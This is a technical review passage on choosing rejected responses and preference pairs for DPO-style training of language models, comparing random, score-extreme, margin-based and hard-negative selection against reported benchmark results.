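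Random selection did not prevent the harm from a weak reward model, though. Some policies beat the starting model in over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Under that reward model, Gemma-2B lost 12.35 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.08, because some runs collapsed and others did not. With active selection, it lost 0.39 points.

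The coverage argument has limits too, because a model doesn't always learn most from its own typical failures. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO, using a stronger model's correct answers as chosen responses and wrong answers from various sources as rejected ones. At every size, wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the model's own, in both programming and mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on held-out programming problems rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of negatives from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model increased from 0% to 100%. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures are often too similar to the correct answer to give a useful contrast.

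A random negative can also be too easy. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports DPO runs on medical exam questions, with a random wrong option as the rejected response. Qwen2.5-7B ended 14 points below its SFT score and Phi-3-mini 8 points below, while the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 7. The exam's writers supplied those options, so the results are weak evidence about random draws from a model's own responses.

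### Pairing the highest with the lowest

Rejecting the lowest-scoring response gives the widest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and makes it less likely that the rejected one is actually better. LLM-jp-4 used this rule with four responses per prompt, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, used it with five.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares the rule with random selection on a pool of 30 responses per prompt, each from a different model. The table shows the change in points after training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO.

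| Selection | Responses judged per prompt | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 |
| Best of four with a random other | 4 | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Highest with lowest | 30 | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 |

Highest-with-lowest has by far the best average, but the whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2. It is no better than a random pair on mathematics and worse on checkable instructions. It also needs 15 times as many judgements as a random pair. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response, because the chosen response is the best of 30 in one row and the best of four or two in the others. With SimPO and another variant, IPO, random pairs did much better than with DPO, provided the dataset was large.

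Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, explain why the better rule might depend on the amount of data. They study reward models, which learn from pairs through the same logistic loss as DPO. Let $F(y)$ be the share of responses that score no higher than $y$, and let $N$ be the number of candidates. When the best of $N$ meets an independent random response, the reward margin that the model should learn between a better response $y$ and a worse one $y'$ is about

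$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

When the best of $N$ meets the worst of another $N$, the margin is about

$$N\left[\log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \log \frac{1-F(y')}{1-F(y)}\right].$$

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the first expression is $0.59N$ and the second is $2.20N$. A wider margin is easier to learn from a few noisy examples. But as $N$ grows, nearly every comparison is between a response at the very top and one at the very bottom, with few comparisons among the responses in between. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity.

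The experiments compared rejecting the lowest-scoring response with rejecting a random one, using responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response gave a more accurate reward model when there were few pairs, and about the same accuracy when there were many. In a synthetic test with random negatives, two candidates per prompt eventually beat eight by up to 10 points, as the theory predicts, but on the real prompts large candidate pools never did worse than small ones. The experiments covered only reward models, so they do not show how a policy trained on the same pairs would behave.

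### What happens when the pool grows to hundreds

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the best and worst of 200 responses don't make a better training pair than the best and worst of five. Their four models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after SFT on chat data, and the instruction-tuned releases of both. They sampled each model's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

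Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the length-controlled win rate of all four models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 31.86% to 45.23%. With only two responses, pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring is the same as choosing a random pair, so these gains show that a somewhat larger score gap works better than an arbitrary one. Sampling more than five responses brought little or no further gain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.88% with 20 samples, then fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The other instruction-tuned model also improved slightly before declining, and the two SFT models fluctuated or got worse.

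To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was at fault, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They paired each of the seven with every other, using the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. This gave 21 pairings, or 84 training runs across four models.

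Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ did best in most cases. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses. Pairs with a small gap did badly, and $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ reached only 34.63%. No pairing left a model below its starting score, which was 23.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

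| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ+2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ−2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ−σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ+σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ+2σ | 28.42 | – |

With the same chosen response, a rejected response of average score beats the lowest-scoring of 400 by 6 or 7 points. Random draws from a large pool also score $\mu$ on average, but about one in six would score above $\mu+\sigma$, where the results are poor. Truly random negatives, which Xiao and colleagues did not train on, might therefore do somewhat worse than the row for $\mu$. The table is still the best evidence that the lowest-scoring response of a very large pool is a worse negative than a random one.

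The evidence for $\mu-2\sigma$ in particular is weaker. When the highest-scoring response is the chosen one, the scores for $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu$ are within a point of each other, which is too close to tell apart with single runs on 805 instructions. The 3-point lead over the usual rule also depends on which baseline is used. The SimPO developers had reported 48.2% for the same model trained with DPO on the best and worst of five responses, which matches the 48.18% that Xiao and colleagues got from their best pairing at 200 samples.

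Rejected responses at $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ in the 200-sample pool gave 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the 43.11% for the minimum. These two results add little, because if scores are roughly normal, the response closest to either position is usually the minimum itself, and the three runs used much the same data. The 1-point spread between them roughly measures how much results vary from run to run.

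Xiao and colleagues attribute the minimum's poor performance to overfitting. The gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and they argue that the logistic loss saturates at such gaps, so that training fits outliers and learns little that generalizes. But the reward-model margin doesn't enter the DPO loss. Every pair starts with an implicit-reward margin of zero and full weight, however far apart its scores are. The loss can saturate only if these pairs are also easy for the policy to separate. Their training curves suggest that they are, since among six datasets with the highest-scoring response as chosen, the loss fell lowest on the one with the lowest-scoring response as rejected.

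### The lowest of five

Drawing 200 samples just to locate $\mu-2\sigma$ is impractical for most developers. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples available. They describe the lowest of five as an effective proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$ when samples are few.

If rewards are normal, it isn't a close one. The table shows where the rejected response falls on average under different rules.

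| Rejected response | Average position |
|---|---|
| Random, from five without the best | μ − 0.29σ |
| Lowest of 5 | μ − 1.16σ |
| Lowest of 27 | μ − 2.00σ |
| Lowest of 200 | μ − 2.75σ |
| Lowest of 400 | μ − 2.97σ |

The lowest of five scores is, on average, much closer to $\mu-\sigma$ than to $\mu-2\sigma$, and it falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ only about one time in nine. The approximation $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ is meant for large $n$, and for five samples it gives $\mu-1.79\sigma$, which is too low. For the lowest score to average $\mu-2\sigma$, a trainer would need about 27 samples.

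The rule can work even if it is a poor stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, since $\mu-\sigma$ did nearly as well in the 400-sample test. With the rule, all four models improved steadily as the pool grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The rule also worked for that model with a second reward model, Skywork, though gains levelled off. But only the chosen response improves across these runs, while the rejected one stays the same, so they show that a moderately bad negative is good enough and that better chosen responses help. This fits a finding by Pan and colleagues, cited by Cai and colleagues, that the quality of the chosen response often matters more than its contrast with the rejected one.

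The same arithmetic helps reconcile Xiao and colleagues' results with those of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest worked well. The lowest of 30 normally distributed scores falls on average at $\mu-2.04\sigma$, almost exactly the position that Xiao and colleagues favour. Scores of responses from 30 different models may not be normally distributed, so the match may be a coincidence.

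This result is also puzzling because the lowest of 60 scores should fall near $\mu-2.3\sigma$, only slightly further out, yet with 60 samples the usual rule had already dropped to 42.98%. Either single runs are noisier than they look, or real scores have a longer lower tail than a normal distribution, so that the minimum is often an abnormal response, such as a broken or garbled text. In the second case, a few odd texts would cause the drop, rather than the wide gap itself.

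### Selecting whole pairs by margin

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one maximizes the reward-model margin within each prompt. A trainer can also compare margins across prompts and keep only the pairs with the largest ones. This drops prompts whose responses all score about the same, so it affects the choice of prompts as much as the choice of negatives.

The main defence of this rule comes from Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*. They argue that noisy labels make a model learn preferences that are too weak, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. Suppose that the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \omega^*\rangle$, where $\phi$ lists features of the response and $\omega^*$ holds the true parameters. The better response then leads by a margin $m > 0$. The judge, however, acts on $m + \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a random error with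 mean zero, and so prefers the better response with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\big[\sigma(m+\zeta)\big] < \sigma(m).$$

The inequality holds for errors that are small compared with the margin, because $\sigma$ flattens above zero, so an error that raises the margin changes the probability less than an equal error that lowers it. A model fitted to these labels learns a margin smaller than $m$, which pulls its parameters towards zero.

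For example, if the true margin is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal chance, the judge prefers the better response with probability $\tfrac12[\sigma(4)+\sigma(0)] = 0.74$, compared with 0.88 without the error. A model that fits 0.74 exactly learns a margin of 1.05, about half the true one. With a true margin of 6 and the same errors, the probability is 0.99 and the fitted margin is 4.7, only about a fifth below the true one.

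Large-margin pairs therefore suffer less from noise, but selecting them introduces an opposite bias, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. Pairs with the largest observed margins tend to be those where error happened to widen the margin, so a model trained on them learns preferences that are too strong. The two biases do not necessarily cancel. If every selected pair is perfectly separable, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, and Deng and colleagues note that training then needs regularization or early stopping.

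Shrinkage damages the ranking of responses only when noise affects some features more than others. If all parameters shrank by the same factor, the model would still rank every pair correctly. In DPO, the policy would stay closer to the reference policy, as it would with a larger $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ could correct this.

The experiments give the rule mixed support. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), and UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

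| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest reward-model margin | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Largest implicit-reward margin | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Both margins combined (BeeS) | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Used alone, each margin did worse than random selection on one dataset. Deng and colleagues attribute the reward model's failure on HH to dialogues that differ from its training data. Their method, BeeS, converts each margin into a probability that the label is right and combines the probabilities as if they were independent evidence. Two sources at 0.8 combine to 0.94, while one at 0.8 and one at 0.2 combine to 0.5, so a pair ranks high only if no source gives its label a low probability.

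They also applied margin selection to on-policy pairs that already consisted of the best and worst of five responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on all of these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 32.31%. A random tenth gave 31.51%, the tenth with the largest reward-model margins gave 35.10%, and BeeS gave 36.36%. A large margin may not be the only way to get such a gain, since a baseline that favoured pairs in which both responses were about equally related to the prompt scored 34.95%.

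Other researchers select pairs with small implicit-reward margins instead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for this choice because such pairs have larger gradients. This conflicts with Deng and colleagues partly because they used the implicit reward for a different purpose. They computed it with a small separate model trained on 2,000 random pairs and used it as a second check on the label. An implicit reward computed with the policy itself shows how much the policy has already learned from a pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two considerations by subtracting the size of the policy's implicit-reward margin from the size of the reward-model margin. The result is high for pairs where the reward model gives one response a clearly higher score but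 the policy's implicit rewards are still close. In their tests, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest values produced better models than selecting by either margin alone.

Choosing preference pairs may not require a reward model. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs whose two responses differed most in log-probability per token under the reference policy, regardless of which response was more probable. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose from 7.40 to 7.80 with 31% of the data. They compared these subsets with the full dataset but not with random subsets of the same size.

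Not every pair needs a large margin. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) filters out noisy pairs and removes some of those with small margins, but then arranges the training batches so that each contains a wide range of margins. The margin here is the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. Length-controlled win rates rose by 3.4 points on average for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, though part of the gain may come from an extra term in the loss.

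### Reward-model errors and length

A score reflects both quality and error, so the lowest score in a large pool tends to include a large negative error. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normal, and that each accounts for half of the variance in scores. A response that scores $2.75\sigma$ below the mean is then, on average, only $1.37\sigma$ below it in quality, and the rest is error. The lowest-scoring response is on average better than its score suggests, but it still has the lowest expected quality in the pool. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why using the lowest-scoring response as the negative produces worse models than using one that scores $\mu-2\sigma$.

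Errors in real reward models can be worse than that. Huang and colleagues show a pair from a SimPO dataset in which the rejected response was correct, but the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher. The policy's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. Selecting pairs by reward-model margin would rank this pair highly despite its false negative. Deng and colleagues found a similar problem in pairs built to have the widest possible margin under one strong reward model. Many of these pairs looked ambiguous when scored by a second reward model with similar benchmark results.

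Length bias is a more systematic error. If a reward model favours long answers, the lowest-scoring response will tend to be short, and the pairs will teach the policy to write more. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time generating new responses and taking the pair with the largest reward-model margin. Average answer length grew from 2,173 after the first round to 2,860 after the third. Over those rounds, the plain win rate rose by 9 points but the length-controlled rate rose by only 4. When BeeS selected a quarter of the pairs, answers still grew to 2,774, so a second check on the labels did little to stop the growth.

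Length does not seem to explain why the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses makes a worse negative, however. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the plain win rate fell from 47.86% with 5 samples to 42.04% with 400, and the length-controlled rate fell from 45.23% to 42.01%. If length were the cause, only the length-controlled rate should have fallen.

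## Should the rejected response be close to the chosen one?

A trainer who selects the rejected response by score decides how bad it should be. The trainer can also consider how easily the model could mistake it for a good one. Researchers call easily mistaken responses hard negatives, and the idea is older than preference training.

Researchers had already trained models against wrong examples that resemble right ones in other areas of machine learning, including search. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns a question and every passage in a collection into vectors. Training moves the question's vector towards that of a relevant passage and away from those of irrelevant ones. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, trace how scores on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, rose as developers picked harder irrelevant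 passages. Each question scores one divided by the position of the relevant passage, or zero if that passage is not in the first ten, and the average over all questions is called the mean reciprocal rank. Training with random irrelevant passages gave 0.261, and training with ones that shared many words with the question gave 0.299. ANCE, which repeatedly searches the collection with the partly trained network and uses the irrelevant passages it ranks highest, reached 0.330.

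Those top-ranked passages were a risky source, because most of them were unlabelled. RocketQA's developers, who built another retriever, estimated that 70% of the unlabelled passages near the top were relevant. They used a slower, more accurate network to filter out those that seemed relevant and reached 0.370, though other differences between the two systems may account for some of that gain.

### Three meanings of "hard"

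In retrieval, a hard negative is usually a passage whose vector lies close to the question's. For language-model responses, researchers use "hard" in at least three ways. In this invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the chosen response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

| Meaning of "hard" | Possible rejected response | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Close in reward | "Canberra, I think." | Small reward-model margin |
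| Likely under the current policy | "Sydney is Australia's capital." | High log-probability or implicit reward |
| Close in wording or reasoning | "The capital of Australia is Canbrera." | Few edits, or similar embeddings |

A good reward model would score the Sydney answer far below the chosen one, but a weak policy may write it often. The misspelling differs from the chosen response by only a couple of letters, though the policy would almost never produce it.

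Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the first meaning in *HPS*. They consider good embeddings of generated responses impractical to get, so they replace closeness in embedding space with closeness in reward. Their method draws each rejected response with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward-model score, so it picks the runner-up more often than the worst response. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the margin between the best response and its closest competitor was 89% larger on average than with DPO and similar methods. This is weak evidence that the model answers better, because the loss is designed to widen that margin and the reward scores of the generated responses were only comparable to those of the other methods.

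Several findings seem to conflict because they rest on different meanings of "close". Xiao and colleagues got poor results from pairs with small reward-model margins, and Razin and colleagues linked similar hidden embeddings to likelihood displacement. Neither result rules out a benefit from using rejected responses that the policy is likely to write, since such a response can have a low reward and share little wording with the chosen one.

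### Rejected responses as samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derive a selection rule of the second kind from a statistical problem, fitting a distribution whose total is too expensive to compute. They define

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big).$$

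Here $\mu$ is a proposal distribution, which can be any source the trainer can draw responses from, such as the reference policy. The exponential raises the share of responses with high implicit rewards, and the normalizing constant $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\mu$ is the reference policy, $p_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}$. This is the policy itself when $\beta = 1$, but at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$ it is a blend much closer to the reference.

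Maximum likelihood makes the chosen response as probable as possible under $p_\theta$. Leaving out a term that does not depend on $\theta$, the loss is $-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \log Z_\theta(x)$, and its gradient is

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

A training step raises the implicit reward of the chosen response and lowers the average implicit reward of all responses, weighted by their current probability under $p_\theta$. Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so the trainer must estimate this average from samples, which serve as rejected responses. If the trainer draws a single sample $y_l$ from $\mu$ and approximates $Z_\theta(x)$ by $\exp(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)) + \exp(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l))$, which is the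 DPO loss.

On this view, a good rejected response is one that gives an accurate estimate of the gradient, and the formula implies drawing it from $p_\theta$. Chen and colleagues approximate such draws with contrastive divergence, a method that Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002. It starts from an observed example and takes a few random steps towards the distribution of interest, often just one. Their algorithm, Monte-Carlo-based preference optimization (MC-PO), takes one step over a ready-made candidate pool. It gives the chosen response $y_0$ and each rejected candidate $y_1, \dots, y_M$ the weight

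$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{M}\exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)}$$

and draws one response with these probabilities. This rule is the Monte Carlo kernel. Because the weights come from the current policy, the rejected response for a prompt can change during training without any new text generation.

In the worked example from the first section, candidate A had an implicit reward of −0.8 and candidate B had one of 0.2, so the kernel draws B about 2.7 times as often as A. As written, the kernel can also draw the chosen response as the rejected one. The updates that raise and lower its probability then cancel, and the model learns nothing from the pair. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the kernel draws all candidates with equal probability. It starts to favour hard negatives only as the policy moves away from the reference.

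The kernel's formula favours responses whose likelihood has risen, although Chen and colleagues describe it as favouring responses with a high likelihood under the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log-probability rose from −160 to −150 has an implicit reward of 1, while one whose log-probability fell from −80 to −90 has an implicit reward of −1. The kernel is 7.4 times as likely to draw the first response, even though the second is still far more probable under the policy.

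The theory also supports the algorithm less closely than the derivation suggests. The gradient formula above applies no further weight to a sample drawn by the kernel, but MC-PO trains on the pair with the DPO loss, which multiplies the update by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit-reward margin. Hardness is therefore counted twice, once in the sampling and once in the loss, and candidate B has about 5.4 times the influence of A instead of 2.7. One of the paper's proofs that the gradient estimate is unbiased also assumes that the chosen response comes from $p_\theta$, but in the experiments it is the top-ranked response in a pool. MC-PO is best seen as a well-motivated heuristic, and the case for it rests on its results.

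### MC-PO against random negatives

The main experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one. Ordinary DPO picked the rejected response at random, so it is also the test of random selection. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues instead sampled six responses per prompt from the model itself. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding user prompts.

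| Starting model | Test | DPO, random negatives | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

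MC-PO came out ahead in every row, and it beat all ten competing methods in five of the six comparisons. The largest gains, on Mistral-7B, are the least certain because DPO's results on that model varied so much between runs. On the Llama models, the gains range from 0.8 to 3.5 points, without a correction for answer length. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was modest because its six responses were too similar.

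Pairing the chosen response with every rejected candidate took four times the training compute but worked less well than selecting candidates with MC-PO. Llama-3.1-8B-SFT trained on all the pairs scored 34.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 59.6% on Arena-Hard, both lower than with MC-PO. Always taking the candidate with the lowest weight gave poor and erratic results, while always taking the highest did about as well as sampling when the pool was good. Sampling and taking the highest both did worse as Chen and colleagues removed the higher-ranked candidates. This also shrank the pool, so the decline could reflect fewer candidates as well as worse ones.

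Another test separates the second meaning of "hard" from the third. Chen and colleagues swapped two tokens in each chosen response and added the damaged copy to the pool of candidates. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the damaged copy as the rejected response, it won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Random selection from the pool, which sometimes picked the damaged copy, gave 23.6%, and MC-PO gave 29.0%. The damaged copy was useless as a rejected response even though its wording was nearly identical to the chosen one, which is consistent with the work on likelihood displacement.

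In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues compared the kernel with random selection on fresh responses, regenerating the data from the current policy in three batches during training. Both methods reached 72.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while the kernel led on Arena-Hard by 77.7% to 73.3%. Responses drawn at random from an up-to-date policy are already ones it is likely to write, which may be why the kernel did no better than random selection on AlpacaEval 2. Training with the kernel was also about 30% slower than with DPO.

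### Near-misses in mathematics

Mathematics suits the third meaning because a solution can follow the right method for several steps and still be wrong. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a checker that compares a solution with a reference solution. It rates the meaning of the steps, missing or redundant steps, their order, logical consistency, algebra and the final answer, then combines the six ratings into a "wrongness" score. They kept roughly 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 solutions. The rejected solutions had wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one clear structural or logical fault, and they favoured solutions in which the model was confident.

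One problem is to find the change from 20 dollars after buying four notebooks at 3 dollars each with 10% off. The rejected solution correctly finds a total of 10.80 dollars, but then subtracts 12 from 20 and answers 8.00. With the paper's weights, its wrongness score is 0.37. A solution wrong only in its final answer would score 0.25 and fall below the threshold, so the method selects for flawed reasoning more than for slips.

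Lu and colleagues compared these pairs with random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, on three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned on MetaMathQA | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 0.5 |
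| Fine-tuned on MetaMathQA | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

Random pairs lowered accuracy on MATH for all three models, and hard negatives raised it. The gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, but the choice of negatives may not explain all of the difference. In the random pairs, the chosen solution only needed the right final answer, while in the hard-negative pairs it also had to pass a check for sound reasoning. The hard-negative runs also gave some pairs more weight than others. That weighting favours solutions in which the model has low confidence, which is odd because the selection rule requires high confidence.

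*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACE, which leaves the rejected solution unchanged and writes a chosen solution close to it. The model attempts each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, they form a pair, and if both are right, PACE drops the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can recover the right answer from the remaining steps. The pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 according to a sentence encoder. This does not show that the texts are nearly identical, since an encoder is likely to rate any two solutions to the same problem as similar.

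The alternative method sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and paired one that passed an answer check with a random one that failed. Sampling more solutions yields pairs for harder problems, where correct answers are rare. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | 2 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |
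| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

PACE roughly matched 16 samples while using about a fifth to a quarter of the processing time, so its main advantage is speed. Pairs from two samples, without corrections, scored within a point of PACE on every model. On Qwen3-0.6B without extended reasoning, PACE scored 34.1, compared with 36.3 for 16 samples.

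The clearest evidence for closeness comes from a variant of PACE that paired the corrected solutions with random negatives. The Llama model's average fell from 22.2 to 19.8, below even the two-sample baseline. A correction seems to help mainly when it is paired with the error it corrects. Cai and colleagues had found that wrong answers from smaller models made better negatives than the trained model's own, but their chosen answers came from a stronger model and had no particular connection to the trained model's mistakes.

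### When the negative is not worse

Closeness in reward is the riskiest kind of hardness, because it also makes the label unreliable. If two responses differ in reward by 0.2, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the better one only 55% of the time, so 45% of such pairs have their labels reversed. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the reversed pairs cancel most of the gradient from the others, leaving a tenth of what fully correct labels would give. If the rewards differ by 3, about nine-tenths is left. A close pair can therefore produce a large gradient on its own but contribute very little to training on average.

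Even researchers who favour hard negatives guard against this. In the experiments for the 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the second-ranked response to each Nectar prompt to reduce noise in the pairs. They then used the kernel to search for hard negatives only among responses ranked third or lower.

The problem remains even when answers can be checked automatically, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If such a solution becomes the chosen response, the rejected one may be no worse. Rao and colleagues had people examine solutions that had passed the automatic check. They found flaws in 28% of the passing solutions when two attempts were enough to get one pass and one failure, and in 49% when it took five to eight attempts. Language models acting as judges caught far fewer of these flaws.

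They also replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the problems and trained the Llama model for four rounds. With 16 samples per problem, 28.1% of the samples matched the false answer, compared with 4.9% for PACE. Final accuracy was 19.1 with 16 samples and 20.4 with PACE. With two samples and no corrections, accuracy dropped to 12.7 even though only 4.3% of the samples matched the false answer, so the share of bad pairs alone doesn't explain the outcome. PACE checks each correction and rejects many solutions that cannot validly lead to "0". This filtering probably contributes more to PACE's robustness than the closeness of the pairs does.

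### Pairs beyond the model's ability

A correctly labelled pair can still be too hard. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) first recorded when a model learns each pair, defined as the training step after which the pair's implicit-reward margin stays above 0.4. They tracked 300 held-out pairs over 40 training runs with four models and different samples of data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

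Recording these steps takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used a measure that needs less. They split the dataset in half, trained a copy of the model on each half with DPO, and computed each copy's loss on the pairs it had not seen. They repeated this three times and averaged the losses to get a validation loss for each pair. For each model, this validation loss had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the average learning step.

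They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to difficult. Win rates, as judged by a reward model, rose at first and fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easier pairs in random order worked about as well, so leaving out the difficult pairs mattered more than the order. The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate was 27.1% for Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and 24.9% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2%. The gains were even larger without length control, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer responses. They also took the ordinary DPO scores from the SimPO paper, so the comparison is between different teams' training runs.

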